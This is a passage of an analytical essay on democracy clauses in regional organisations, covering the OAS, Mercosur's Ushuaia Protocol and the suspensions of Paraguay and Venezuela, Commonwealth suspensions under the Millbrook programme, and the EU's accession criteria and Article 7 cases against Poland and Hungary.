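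A democracy clause puts little pressure on a government that does not value its membership. A departing state keeps its legal duties during the two-year notice period, and some last longer. Nicaragua, for example, was still a party to the American Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty, when it left the OAS. But a state that has expelled the organisation's staff loses little more by ignoring those duties. Refusing to recognise a withdrawal is more useful later, when a different government may want to return.

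After an American military incursion into Caracas in January 2026, Delcy Rodríguez became interim president of Venezuela and restored relations with the United States. According to Diario Primicia's *OEA insta a Venezuela a nombrar un representante para retomar su participación* (2026), OAS Secretary General Albert Ramdin urged her government in September to name a representative to the organization. He said Venezuela did not need to rejoin because it had never ceased to be a member, and he offered help with a transition to elections. Ramdin saw no sign that the government planned to name anyone, but he hinted at private talks.

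### Mercosur's Ushuaia Protocol

Mercosur's clause also grew out of an attempted coup. When General Lino Oviedo challenged Paraguay's president in 1996, three foreign ministers from the bloc travelled there and threatened Paraguay with exclusion if the president fell. The president stayed in office, and that June the members declared democracy a condition of taking part in Mercosur. They made the commitment a treaty in 1998 with the Ushuaia Protocol.

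The academic article *Questioning Paraguay's Suspension from MERCOSUR* sets out the Protocol's procedure. After a rupture of the democratic order, the other members consult one another and the affected state. If consultation fails, they choose a penalty proportionate to the gravity of the case, ranging from exclusion from meetings to suspension of all rights and obligations under the bloc's treaties. They decide by consensus, without the affected state, and the measures end once they agree that democracy has been fully restored. In a bloc of four, suspending one member therefore requires the agreement of the other three.

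The Protocol does not define a rupture. Members signed a second version in 2011 that also covered threats to democracy and allowed them to close borders and cut trade, but it was not in force when the first case arose in 2012.

### Paraguay, 2012

On 15 June 2012 a police operation to clear landless farmers from an estate in eastern Paraguay ended with 17 people dead. Congress blamed President Fernando Lugo, a former Catholic bishop whose election had ended six decades of rule by the Colorado Party. The lower house impeached Lugo on 21 June for performing his duties badly, and the Senate removed him the next day by 39 votes to 4. His lawyers had about two hours to present a defence. According to the written accusation, the charges were common knowledge and needed no proof.

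Paraguay's constitution allows impeachment for poor performance and lets the Senate decide the verdict. On the night the Senate removed President Lugo, he said he accepted the vote. His vice-president took over, the army stayed in its barracks, and the Supreme Court later rejected Lugo's challenge.

A week later the presidents of Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay met in Mendoza. They suspended Paraguay from Mercosur's organs and deliberations, removing its vote and veto, until democratic order was fully re-established (Mercosur, 2012). Trade and payments for development projects in Paraguay continued. Their decision also allowed new Mercosur rules to enter into force during the suspension once the other three members had adopted them. At the same summit the three presidents announced that Venezuela would become a full member. Venezuela had signed its accession agreement in 2006, and only Paraguay's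 Congress had not yet ratified it.

Paraguay sued before Mercosur's Permanent Review Tribunal, whose *Laudo N° 01/2012* (2012) records both sides' arguments. Paraguay denied that there had been any rupture. It also argued that the three governments had skipped the consultations the Protocol requires, and that a summit of presidents was not a Mercosur body with the power to bind members.

The three governments answered that Lugo's trial was so summary that it denied him due process and broke the democratic order. They said they had spoken to Paraguayan politicians before the vote and asked them to respect his right to a defence. They also argued that the Protocol prescribed no formalities and that they had chosen the mildest penalty available. On Venezuela, they said that approving an application requires unanimity, and that Paraguay's government had already joined in that approval. Declaring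 that the new member had entered was a separate step, and they argued that letting a suspended state block it would have made the democracy clause ineffective.

*Questioning Paraguay's Suspension from MERCOSUR* accepts that the impeachment was dubious but argues that the members used the clause strategically, above all to bring in Venezuela. The timing supports this, as does a remark by Uruguay's president, José Mujica, who defended the admission by saying that political considerations had far outweighed legal ones. The article also reports an objection by Celso Lafer, a former Brazilian foreign minister, that applies even if the suspension was lawful. Mercosur's rules require decisions by consensus with all members present. Lafer reasoned that a suspended member might have to accept routine decisions made without it, but that admitting a new member changes the bloc itself and should have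 waited.

Lafer's argument is persuasive because waiting would have done little harm. Venezuela's application was already six years old, and Paraguay was due to hold an election in April 2013. The other members lifted the suspension when the winner took office that August, and Paraguay's Congress ratified Venezuela's accession in December. The suspension itself is easier to defend. The trial was unfair by ordinary standards, and the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, an autonomous OAS body with no stake in Mercosur's enlargement, also condemned it.

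### Who decides that democracy has broken down

Paraguay's own institutions found the removal lawful, but three neighbouring governments disagreed. The OAS took a third position. Its Secretary General, José Miguel Insulza, criticised the speed of the trial, but after leading a mission to Asunción he advised against suspension and recommended that the OAS support the coming election instead. When a clause leaves "rupture" undefined, whoever votes decides whether the word covers an impeachment that follows the constitution's text but gives the accused no real chance to answer.

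A court could have reviewed that vote. The three governments argued that the matter was purely political and that a trade tribunal had no authority over it. The Tribunal Permanente de Revisión disagreed. By its own terms, the Ushuaia Protocol is an integral part of Mercosur's founding treaty, so the judges held that they could examine whether members had followed its procedures, and that a suspended state could still bring a case.

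Paraguay nevertheless lost. It had used an emergency procedure meant for cases such as perishable goods held up at a border. The other way of going straight to the Tribunal required the consent of the three governments it was suing, and they refused, so Paraguay had no quick way to use its right to judicial review. *Mercosur Review Tribunal rejects Paraguay’s demand against suspension* (MercoPress, 2012) reports that Paraguay had not completed the necessary earlier steps. The Tribunal never ruled on whether the impeachment was a rupture or whether Venezuela's admission was legal.

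Fellow governments still make the judgment. In late 2026 Pedro Alliana replaced Santiago Peña as Paraguay's president, before Peña's term was due to end in 2028. This time the other Mercosur members did not object. La Nación's *Mercosur destaca la transición democrática en Paraguay y acuerda reforzar la seguridad* (2026) reports that their December communiqué described the transition as peaceful, transparent and respectful of the constitutional order.

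### Venezuela's two suspensions from Mercosur

Mercosur suspended Venezuela twice, on different grounds. When Venezuela joined in 2012, it had four years to adopt the bloc's existing rules. It missed the deadline, and in December 2016 the four founding members suspended its rights. In this first suspension the members were enforcing a conduct condition, so they did not have to argue about what democracy means.

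The timing of the decision was still political. Governments less friendly to Maduro had taken office in Argentina and Brazil, and the members had spent months disputing Venezuela's turn in the bloc's rotating presidency. Carmini (2026), in *MERCOSUR*, recalls that dispute as an institutional crisis. Venezuela's foreign minister, Delcy Rodríguez, who is now interim president, protested that older members had not adopted all the rules either. A technical test is easier to verify than a democratic one, but members can still choose when to enforce it.

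The second suspension came under the Ushuaia Protocol. The founding members opened consultations in April 2017, after the Supreme Tribunal moved against the National Assembly. They suspended Venezuela from all the rights and obligations of membership on 5 August, days after Maduro's government held an election for a new assembly with powers above those of the elected legislature. The process took four months, compared with one week for Paraguay. The evidence was also stronger, since the Venezuelan government had disabled an elected legislature, whereas in Paraguay an elected legislature had removed a president. But by suspending Venezuela's obligations as well as its rights, the members gave up their legal claim to its compliance, which they had not done in Paraguay's milder suspension.

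Both suspensions remained in place in December 2026. Mercosur kept Venezuela's return off the agenda of its June summit, as *Mercosul mira novos acordos e descarta debate sobre retorno da Venezuela* (Sobreira, 2026) reported beforehand. In September Peña, then Paraguay's president, called for Venezuela to be reinstated, according to *Paraguay abre la puerta a la reintegración de Venezuela en el Mercosur* (EntornoInteligente, 2026). In *Retorno da Venezuela ao Mercosul chancelaria intervenção dos EUA, avaliam analistas* (Ferreira, 2026), analysts interviewed for Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, objected that reinstating Venezuela would endorse the American intervention.

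On 4 December the presidents of Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay met in Montevideo without Venezuela. Infobae's *La cumbre del Mercosur concluye con acuerdos comerciales, cooperación fronteriza y respaldo* (2026) reports that they reaffirmed the Ushuaia Protocol in full. Under the protocol, they would have to agree that democracy has been fully restored in Venezuela before it could return, which is hard to argue while an interim president governs and the country is still waiting for elections. A free election would remove that obstacle, but to end its 2016 suspension Venezuela would still have to adopt the trade rules it had failed to adopt a decade earlier.

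## Suspension by fellow governments: the Commonwealth

Treaties give the African Union, the OAS and Mercosur the power to suspend members, but the Commonwealth has no founding treaty. Its 56 members belong because the other members accept them, and no court can review a decision about membership. The members' leaders settle important matters by consensus at summits held about every two years.

For decades the Commonwealth had no agreed response to a coup. When the leader of two coups in Fiji declared the country a republic in 1987, the other members' leaders relied on a convention that a member becoming a republic needed their consent to stay. Fiji did not have it, so they treated its membership as lapsed. Military governments that had not turned their country into a republic kept their seats.

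### From Harare to Millbrook

Commonwealth leaders first committed themselves to a common democratic standard in October 1991, at a summit in Zimbabwe hosted by President Robert Mugabe. The Commonwealth's *Harare Declaration* (1991) pledges members to protect "democracy, democratic processes and institutions which reflect national circumstances", along with the rule of law, independent courts and human rights. It sets no penalties, and several of the governments that agreed to it were military or one-party regimes. Emeka Anyaoku, then Secretary-General, later wrote that he had feared the end of the Cold War would marginalise the Commonwealth. In his account, quoted in the Commonwealth's *From the Archive*, promoting democracy gave the organisation a role.

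Leaders soon used the declaration as an entry condition. According to the Commonwealth Secretariat, they agreed in 1993 to admit Cameroon in 1995, provided that by then it had completed its efforts to establish a democratic system. Cameroon joined that year under President Paul Biya, who had governed since 1982.

Penalties came in November 1995 with the Millbrook Action Programme, which leaders adopted at their summit in New Zealand. In it the Commonwealth (1995) set out a sequence of responses to a clear violation of the Harare principles, "particularly" the overthrow of an elected government:

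- The Secretary-General condemns the violation at once, contacts the new rulers and may send an envoy.
- The rulers get up to two years to restore democracy if the country cannot hold elections within about six months.
- Until then, their ministers stay out of ministerial meetings and summits.
- If two years pass without acceptable progress, the country loses access to all Commonwealth meetings and to technical assistance.
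- Members then consider further measures, such as trade restrictions and, "in exceptional cases", suspension from the association itself.

The programme also created the Commonwealth Ministerial Action Group (CMAG), made up of eight foreign ministers and one or two more from the region concerned. Its original task was to recommend measures, but it soon began to suspend governments itself.

In practice, suspension has two degrees. Suspension from the councils, which the Commonwealth now calls partial suspension, bars a government from intergovernmental meetings, but its country can still receive help with restoring democracy. Full suspension removes the country from nearly all Commonwealth activity, including sport. Pakistan competed in the 2002 Commonwealth Games while suspended from the councils, but Fiji, which was fully suspended, missed the 2010 Games. Neither degree affects trade or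 borders, and the Commonwealth imposes few legal duties on its members, so there are few to enforce during a suspension.

### The record

| State | Trigger | Decision | What changed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Military government executed nine activists, November 1995 | Full suspension, 11 November 1995 | Ruler died in June 1998; his successor held elections | Readmitted 29 May 1999, after three and a half years |
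| Pakistan | Army overthrew the elected government, 12 October 1999 | Suspension from the councils, 18 October 1999 | Parliamentary election in 2002; coup leader stayed president and army chief | Readmitted 22 May 2004, after more than four and a half years |
| Pakistan | President imposed emergency rule and removed senior judges, 3 November 2007 | Suspension from the councils, 22 November 2007 | President left the army and ended the emergency; opposition parties won an election | Readmitted 12 May 2008, after less than six months |
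| Fiji | Gunmen took the government hostage and the army assumed power, May 2000 | Suspension from the councils, June 2000 | Court upheld the old constitution; election in 2001 | Readmitted December 2001, after 18 months |
| Fiji | Army overthrew the elected government, 5 December 2006 | Suspension from the councils, 8 December 2006; full suspension from 1 September 2009 | New constitution in 2013; coup leader won the 2014 election | Readmitted 26 September 2014, after nearly eight years |
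| Zimbabwe | Violent and flawed presidential election, March 2002 | Suspension from the councils, 19 March 2002 | Government refused the reforms | Zimbabwe withdrew 7 December 2003, after 21 months |
| Gabon | Officers ousted the president, 30 August 2023 | Suspension from the councils, September 2023 | New constitution; coup leader won the 2025 election | Readmitted 15 July 2025, after 22 months |

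### Nigeria, 1995 to 1999

General Sani Abacha took power in Nigeria in November 1993, a few months after the army annulled a presidential election, and the country kept its Commonwealth seat for the next two years. On the first day of the 1995 summit, his government hanged the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa and eight other campaigners from the oil-producing Ogoni region. Several leaders had hoped that quiet diplomacy would save the men. The next day the leaders suspended Nigeria from membership. Their communiqué, *Commonwealth Heads of Government Meeting* (1995), in the John Major Archive, cited "a serious violation" of the Harare principles. The leaders had gone straight to suspension, which the new programme reserved for exceptional cases, and had done so in response to executions rather than a coup.

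Suspension had little visible effect on Abacha, although Nigeria is usually cited as the Commonwealth's success story because it returned under an elected president, Olusegun Obasanjo, whom Abacha had imprisoned. In 1997 Commonwealth leaders threatened to expel Nigeria if Abacha did not complete a transition to civilian rule by October 1998. By April 1998, all five legal parties had nominated him for president. He died suddenly in June, and his successor, General Abdulsalami Abubakar, began releasing political prisoners within days and handed over power in less than a year. The Commonwealth's penalty was the same before and after Abacha's death, so it cannot explain the timing of the change in policy.

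Suspension may still have influenced Abubakar, who could have tried to stay in power. Readmission was one of several rewards for leaving, and the Commonwealth helped to observe the elections. But the United States and the European Union had also imposed sanctions, and many Nigerians wanted the army out of government. Commonwealth members never agreed on an oil embargo, which would have cut the government's main source of income.

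### Pakistan, suspended twice

CMAG took six days to suspend Pakistan after General Pervez Musharraf overthrew Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif. Musharraf held a parliamentary election in October 2002, just within a three-year limit that Pakistan's Supreme Court had set. Before the vote he gave himself the power to dismiss the new parliament, and he remained both president and head of the army. In late 2003 he promised to give up the army post by the end of the following year. CMAG readmitted Pakistan in May 2004 because of the restored parliament and that promise, which Musharraf then broke.

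Pakistan had meanwhile become valuable to some of the governments judging it. After the attacks of September 2001 it supported the American-led war in Afghanistan, in which British, Canadian and Australian troops were fighting. In March 2004, two months before CMAG's decision, the United States announced that it would make Pakistan a major non-NATO ally. The timing suggests that the alliance helped Musharraf, probably by making ministers readier to accept a weak promise. But Pakistan still stayed suspended for more than two and a half years after the war began, and for 19 months after its election.

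In 2007 the Commonwealth Ministerial Action Group (CMAG) gave Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, ten days to end the state of emergency, leave the army, free detainees and lift restrictions on the media. It suspended Pakistan when the deadline passed. Musharraf resigned from the army six days later and ended the emergency in December. Of these cases, this came closest to prompt compliance, and the demands were specific enough to check. But Musharraf also faced protests by lawyers, pressure from Washington and an election he could not easily avoid. CMAG readmitted Pakistan before the judges he had removed were back in office.

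### Fiji and a timetable set by the coup leader

Fiji's first suspension ended after its Court of Appeal ruled in March 2001 that the constitution was still in force, though the army claimed to have abolished it. The military-backed government accepted the ruling and held an election. Voters kept Laisenia Qarase, the army's choice, as prime minister, and the leader the gunmen had taken hostage did not return to office.

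The military commander, Frank Bainimarama, overthrew Qarase in 2006. In April 2009, after the same court ruled his government unlawful, the president abolished the constitution and reappointed Bainimarama. That July, Bainimarama announced that Fiji would vote in September 2014. CMAG demanded an election by October 2010 and moved to full suspension when he refused. The heavier penalty did not bring the election forward. Fiji voted in September 2014, as Bainimarama had planned, and he won.

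The Commonwealth readmitted Fiji nine days after the vote. Neither the Harare Declaration nor the Millbrook programme bans coup leaders as the AU does, so readmitting Fiji broke no Commonwealth rule.

### Zimbabwe's withdrawal

In 2002 the Commonwealth suspended Zimbabwe from its councils for a year over an election rather than a coup. Mugabe had won a presidential election after a campaign of violence against the opposition, and Commonwealth observers under Abubakar, the general who had returned Nigeria to civilian rule, concluded that conditions had not allowed voters to express their will freely. The other leaders had already delegated the decision to John Howard of Australia, Thabo Mbeki of South Africa and Obasanjo.

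When the year ended, the three disagreed. Mbeki and Obasanjo wanted to readmit Zimbabwe, while Howard wanted stronger measures. The Secretary-General, Don McKinnon, extended the suspension until the next summit, which Obasanjo hosted in Abuja in December 2003. There, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand argued for keeping Zimbabwe out, while South Africa and several of its neighbours wanted it back. Mbeki also backed a candidate to replace McKinnon, but McKinnon won by a wide margin. The leaders extended the suspension without an end date. Mugabe announced Zimbabwe's withdrawal the same day, and no notice period applied because the Commonwealth had no treaty.

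The split helped Mugabe present the dispute as one between Africans and their former colonisers, even though an African general had led the observers and two African presidents had approved the original suspension. The University of Manchester's *How Zimbabwe's government turned international condemnation into political ammunition* describes how the ruling party portrayed outside criticism as an attack on sovereignty. More fundamentally, it suggests, the government left because it saw the required reforms as a threat to its power. Mugabe stayed in office for another 14 years after the withdrawal.

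None of the seven suspensions restored an ousted government. Six were followed by elections, but domestic courts, the rulers' own plans or a ruler's death explain most of the timing. The fastest result came in Pakistan, which was suspended from the councils in 2007, while the two countries under full suspension stayed out for years. Ministers used harsher measures on the governments least willing to change, so this difference does not show that such measures work less well. The rulers' strength at home is a more useful comparison, because Musharraf was already losing power when CMAG made its demands, while Abacha, Bainimarama and Mugabe were not.

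### The 2011 reform

The Millbrook programme never limited CMAG to coups, and in 2002 the leaders declared that it would also deal with violations that "go beyond the unconstitutional overthrow" of governments (quoted by the Commonwealth Human Rights Initiative, a campaigning organisation). CMAG still focused mostly on coups, so at their 2011 summit in Perth, Australia, the leaders listed other situations that should lead it to act, including postponing elections without good reason, preventing parliament from working, undermining the courts, jailing opposition leaders and systematically restricting the press. The Secretary-General was to try private diplomacy first. If that failed, CMAG could add the country to its formal agenda of governments under review and eventually suspend it.

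The new grounds cover many forms of democratic backsliding. But leaders did not accept their advisory panel's proposal for an independent commissioner on democracy and human rights, so foreign ministers still decide whether to take up a case.

In January 2013 Sri Lanka's parliament and president removed the chief justice, although the country's courts had ruled the process unlawful. The Commonwealth Ministerial Action Group (CMAG) did not put Sri Lanka on its formal agenda. Sri Lanka hosted that year's summit, which gave its government the Commonwealth chair for two years and a seat on CMAG.

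Ministers were firmer with the Maldives, where the government had jailed opposition leaders. In September 2016 they warned that they might suspend the country the following March. Like Zimbabwe before it, the Maldives left the Commonwealth, withdrawing that October. It rejoined in February 2020, after voters replaced the president.

The Commonwealth has not suspended Tanzania over its October 2025 election, though it would have done so within weeks of a coup. The opposition leader, Tundu Lissu, was in detention during the election, which ended in deadly violence. CMAG kept Tanzania on its formal agenda in September 2026 (Swahili Today, *Commonwealth Ministers Ask Tanzania To Address Rights, Justice And Accountability Concerns*, 2026). Africa Confidential's *Commonwealth blinks on Tanzania over Lissu and poll violence* (2026) reports that deadlines for releasing Lissu, enacting reforms and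 accounting for the violence then passed with no sign of sanctions. Tanzania's foreign minister represented the president at the November summit in Antigua and Barbuda (Said, *Tanzania uses the CHOGM platform to advance its economic diplomacy*, 2026).

CMAG's membership does not readily explain this caution. The Commonwealth lists CMAG's members as Antigua and Barbuda, Botswana, Canada, Grenada, Malaysia, Malta, Mauritius and Zambia. Freedom House rates most of them Free, unlike most states on the AU's Peace and Security Council. Even democratic governments seem reluctant to suspend a president who is still in office and can cite an official election result.

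### Gabon returns, Zimbabwe waits

The Commonwealth admitted Gabon and Togo in June 2022 as its 55th and 56th members, according to *SAMOA TO HOST CHOGM 2024*, from Uganda's public broadcaster, UBC. A single family had ruled each country since 1967. Fourteen months later, Gabon's army overthrew Ali Bongo minutes after officials declared him the winner of a disputed election, which led to the country's suspension. The Commonwealth was therefore penalising the overthrow of a government that had hardly met the Harare standard when Gabon joined.

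The AU readmitted Gabon in April 2025, the month its coup leader won the presidential election. CMAG, however, waited until July and kept the country on its formal agenda until 1 November 2026. When ministers removed Gabon from the agenda, they welcomed "the restoration of elected constitutional government". They also offered help with the separation of powers, electoral administration and media freedom, which suggests they still saw weaknesses in those areas.

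Zimbabwe has found it harder to get back in. Mugabe's successor, Emmerson Mnangagwa, applied to rejoin in 2018. According to the Commonwealth's *Promoting democracy* page, its observers found a number of deficiencies in the run-up to the 2023 elections. ZIC's *CHOGM keeps Zimbabwe out of Commonwealth for one more term*, from an Australian website, describes a further delay at the October 2024 summit. Mnangagwa's spokesman responded by calling the Commonwealth a "needless albatross", though he said this was a personal opinion.

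The campaign continued in 2026. In October Lindsay Hoyle, the Speaker of Britain's House of Commons, promised to lobby his government for Zimbabwe's return, according to *UK Speaker backs Zimbabwe's Commonwealth return, legislative support* (Chibamu, 2026). *ED Commonwealth invitation boosts readmission hopes* (Josphat, 2026) describes Mnangagwa's invitation to the November summit as a major boost. But the Commonwealth (2026) still counted 56 members when the summit closed on 4 November, the same number as in 2022.

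Mugabe made Zimbabwe's return harder by withdrawing. CMAG can readmit a suspended member, as it did Gabon, but a former member has to apply again. The Secretary-General assesses the applicant and consults every government. The leaders then decide by consensus, so a few opponents can hold up an application for years.

Zimbabwe can meanwhile take part in other international bodies. It won a seat on the UN Security Council for 2027 and 2028, and SADC (2026), the southern African regional bloc, congratulated it in August. Nine days after the Commonwealth summit, *Zimbabwe to submit BRICS accession papers* (2026) reported that the foreign minister was preparing to apply for full membership of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes China and Russia and does not require its members to be democracies.

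## Entry tests and later erosion: the European Union

The European Union sets its most demanding democratic test before a state joins. A candidate can spend a decade changing its courts, laws and civil service to pass it. Once a state is a member, it votes on EU laws and can veto decisions on foreign policy, taxation and the admission of new members. The Union then has much weaker means of holding it to the standard it met on entry. Hungary and Poland joined in 2004. Hungary's government began dismantling the checks on its power in 2010, and Poland's began doing the same in 2015.

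### How a state joins

Article 49 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* allows any European state to apply for membership if it respects the values in Article 2 and is committed to promoting them. Those values are human dignity, freedom, democracy, equality, the rule of law and human rights, including the rights of minorities.

The members' leaders made the test more specific in June 1993, when former communist countries were asking to join. *Conclusions from the Copenhagen European Council* (CVCE, 2012) reproduces their summit text, which contains the Copenhagen criteria. A candidate needs stable institutions that guarantee democracy, the rule of law, human rights and the protection of minorities. It also needs a market economy that can withstand competition inside the Union, and the ability to take on the obligations of membership, including the whole body of EU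 law. The leaders added that the Union's capacity to absorb new members would matter, so a candidate could meet every requirement and still have to wait.

The European Commission, the Union's executive, assesses each application, and the member governments decide unanimously whether to open negotiations. The talks cover 35 chapters of law and policy, which the Union now groups into six clusters. Governments must again agree unanimously to open a cluster or close a chapter. The chapters on courts, fundamental rights and justice open first and close last, so the Commission can monitor them throughout and hold up other chapters if reforms stall. The European Parliament must then consent by a majority of all its members, and every member state must ratify the accession treaty.

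Existing members can add their own demands at each unanimous vote. Greece blocked talks with Macedonia from 2009 because it objected to the country's name. Hungary held up Ukraine's bid for two years, until 3 June 2026, according to Brussels Signal's *Hungary lifts veto on Ukraine's EU accession bid* (2026). It gave way after an agreement with Kyiv on minority rights, and TVP World's *Ukraine opens first EU accession talks as Hungary drops veto* reports that all 27 members then endorsed opening the cluster on democracy and the rule of law. Minority rights are part of the Copenhagen test, but a country's name is not. In the United Nations, the International Court's 1948 opinion would forbid a member from openly making its consent depend on an added demand, but EU members face no equivalent limit.

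### The external incentives model

The political scientists Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2004), in *Governance by conditionality*, proposed what became known as the external incentives model to explain why governments accept such an intrusive process. The model treats accession as a bargain. The EU offers a reward with conditions attached, and a government meets them if it values the reward more than what it would lose at home by complying.

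In a 2017 conference paper, *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe*, the two researchers tested the model against later events. They distinguish four influences on whether a government complies. The first is the reward, which attracts more compliance when it is larger and nearer. The second is whether the conditions clearly tell the government what it has to do. The third is credibility, because the government must believe that the EU will grant the reward if it complies and withhold it otherwise. The fourth is what the government could lose at home by complying, such as an election, a coalition partner or control of the courts.

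A simple inequality captures the core of the argument. A government complies when

(p − q) × R > C

Here R is the value of membership to the government and C is the domestic cost of meeting the conditions. The probability of admission is p if the government complies and q if it does not. The promise of admission is credible when p is high, and the threat of exclusion is credible when q is low.

Suppose a government values membership at 100 and would lose 50 by freeing its courts. It expects an 80% chance of admission if it complies and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Complying therefore adds 70 to its expected reward, more than the 50 it would lose, so the government frees the courts. If a quarrel with an existing member cuts its chance of admission after complying to 40%, complying adds only 30, and the government refuses.

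After accession, the government already has the 100 from membership, and the EU can only threaten to take something away. If the government values its vote at 60 but sees a 2% chance of losing it, complying is worth 1.2. It still loses 50 by keeping the courts free. A government that accepted the reform as a candidate therefore has good reason to undo it as a member, even if its leaders' views have not changed.

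The EU loses some of this leverage before the candidate joins. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier point out that as talks advance, the EU's investment in the candidate makes its promise of admission more credible but its threat to refuse admission less credible.

### What the model explains

Slovakia is a good example of an applicant facing a credible threat of exclusion. In 1997 the Commission found that Slovakia, under Prime Minister Vladimír Mečiar, was the only applicant that failed the political criteria. When the EU opened negotiations in March 1998, it invited six countries, including Hungary and Poland (Hansard 2000), but not Slovakia. Opposition parties formed a government after an election that September, and Slovakia caught up and joined with the others in 2004. Mečiar never met the conditions, so if the EU's pressure worked, it did so by giving voters and opposition parties a reason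 to replace him.

The promise of membership was weaker in south-eastern Europe. Turkey and Macedonia made early progress, but the paper finds that they regressed once it became clear that the EU would not reward them soon. Majorities in opinion polls opposed Turkish membership whether or not Turkey met the conditions, which made p low.

The model only partly fits the record after accession. Most of the states that joined from 2004 have obeyed single-market rules better than older members, although the model predicts that compliance will fall. The model fits the record on democracy better. Romania's government broke the rule of law while trying to impeach an unpopular president, but largely complied when EU leaders objected. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier explain that it did not need those methods to stay in office, while the governments of Hungary and Poland had much more to lose by complying.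 The model does not explain why the worst erosion began in those two countries and not in their neighbours.

### The steps of Article 7

The treaty's remedy for erosion is Article 7. The table gives the votes needed in a Union of 27, where all 26 states other than the accused can vote.

| Finding or measure | Who may propose it | Who decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear risk of a serious breach of EU values | Nine member states, the Parliament or the Commission | 21 of the other 26 governments in the Council, with the Parliament's consent | A formal warning, with possible recommendations |
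| Serious and persistent breach | Nine member states or the Commission | The other 26 leaders unanimously, with the Parliament's consent | The Council may consider suspension |
| Suspension of rights | No separate proposal needed | At least 19 of the 26 governments, representing 65% of their population | Loss of "certain rights", which may include voting |

The Council, where national ministers meet, must hear the accused government before issuing the warning. The Parliament's consent requires two thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all its members. A single leader can block a finding of serious and persistent breach by voting against it, but not by abstaining.

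The *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* does not require a warning before the finding of a breach, so the Commission could skip the warning. Suspension needs only a qualified majority, which ECNL (2025), a centre for non-profit law, defines as 72% of the participating states with 65% of their population. A suspended state keeps its duties (Council of the EU, *Article 7 procedures*), and the treaty contains no power to expel it.

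The unanimity rule lets two governments under scrutiny protect each other. Hungary and Poland can each veto the leaders' judgment against the other. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán said in January 2016 that Hungary would never support sanctions against Poland. Some lawyers have proposed trying both states together so that neither could vote, but the treaty excludes only "the Member State in question" from the vote, and nobody has tested whether that phrase can cover two states.

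This alliance does not fully explain why the Council never voted on a warning to Hungary or Poland. Blocking a warning takes six governments, and each country could supply only one in the other's case. Ministers may have feared losing the vote, or expected a condemned government to retaliate in areas where decisions require unanimity. Many were probably also reluctant to judge a colleague whose vote they would soon need.

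### Austria, 2000

The EU added a warning stage to Article 7 after a dispute over Austria, in which the other governments acted before any breach had occurred.

The far-right Freedom Party came second in Austria's October 1999 election with 27% of the vote. Its leader, Jörg Haider, had praised Nazi employment policy and veterans of the Waffen-SS. When the centre-right People's Party formed a coalition with the Freedom Party in February 2000, the other 14 EU members cut political contacts with Austria's government. They also withdrew support from Austrians seeking international posts and received Austrian ambassadors only at a technical level. The 14 states acted in parallel rather than through the EU, so Austria kept its vote and all its other rights as a member.

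The 14 governments argued that they should make their opposition clear before a party with such a record could do harm. But Austria's election had been free, the coalition had a parliamentary majority, and it had barely begun to govern. Other member states had said little when a party with fascist roots entered Italy's government in 1994. A democracy clause is hard to defend on democratic grounds if it penalises the result of a free election, even when the winners' views alarm neighbouring countries.

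The 14 also had no agreed way to end the dispute. In July they asked three experts, including former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari, for an assessment. The experts reported in September that the Austrian government was respecting European values and that continuing the measures would be counterproductive, because they had stirred up nationalist feeling. The 14 lifted the measures within days. On the experts' advice, the Treaty of Nice added a preventive stage to Article 7, in which the accused state must be heard. When the Freedom Party returned to government in 2017, the other members took no similar action.

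### Poland, 2017 to 2024

Poland was the first state to face the new procedure. After the nationalist Law and Justice party won the 2015 election, Poland's new leaders kept three lawfully elected judges off the Constitutional Tribunal and gave parliament the power to choose most members of the council that nominates judges. They also lowered the retirement age for Supreme Court judges, which would have removed more than a third of them. On 20 December 2017, the Commission proposed a warning under Article 7. Ministers questioned Poland at several hearings over the next six years but did not vote on the warning.

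The Commission got further by suing Poland at the EU's Court of Justice, where other governments have no veto. In October 2018 the Court ordered Poland to put the retired Supreme Court judges back to work, and within weeks it did. A later case concerned a chamber that could discipline judges for their rulings. Poland ignored an order to stop the chamber's work, and in October 2021 the Court imposed a fine of €1 million a day. Poland refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the money from Poland's EU funds. The government abolished the chamber in 2022 but created another in its place and kept its wider control over judicial appointments.

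Law and Justice lost its majority in October 2023. Donald Tusk, a former president of the European Council, became prime minister in December and in February 2024 presented a plan to restore independent courts. Within days, the Commission cleared the way for Poland to receive up to €137 billion. On 29 May it withdrew its proposal and closed the Article 7 case.

Most of the promised court laws had not yet passed. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, could veto them, and thousands of judges appointed under the disputed system were still in office. The Commission's defenders can reply that Article 7(1) concerns the risk of future breaches, which is lower under a government that accepts court rulings. Still, the Commission accepted a plan from Tusk after years of demanding enacted law from the previous government. A different election result could raise the risk again while those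 judges remain in office.

### Hungary keeps its vote

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010, enough to replace the constitution without other parties' votes. It redrew the electoral system and placed allies in the courts, the prosecution service and the media regulator. Hungary lost an EU lawsuit over one early measure, which forced older judges to retire, and complied with the ruling by changing the law. But the government kept much of what it had gained, because new judges had already taken many of the posts and most of the judges who had lost them received compensation instead of their old jobs.

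The European Parliament made the Article 7 proposal on Hungary. On 12 September 2018, 448 members voted in favour, 197 voted against and 48 abstained. The proposal needed two thirds of the votes cast, and it had 69% without the abstentions but just under 65% with them. Hungary asked the Court of Justice to annul the vote, arguing that the Parliament should have counted the abstentions. The Court ruled in 2021 that abstentions were not votes cast.

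Hungary lost its reliable protector when Poland's government changed in 2023, but in January 2024 Slovakia's new prime minister, Robert Fico, said he would not agree to punish Hungary. Hungary also continued to use its own vetoes. In early 2026 it held up a €90 billion EU loan to Ukraine for two months (Liboreiro, 2026, *EU approves €90 billion loan for Ukraine after Hungary lifts controversial veto*). More than seven years after the Parliament's vote, Hungary had not lost any membership rights under Article 7.

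### Making money conditional

The EU designed its 2020 conditionality regulation to avoid this deadlock. The Commission proposes to withhold money, and the Council decides by a qualified majority, normally 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the Union's population. Hungary and Poland together have only about a tenth of the population, so they cannot block a measure by themselves.

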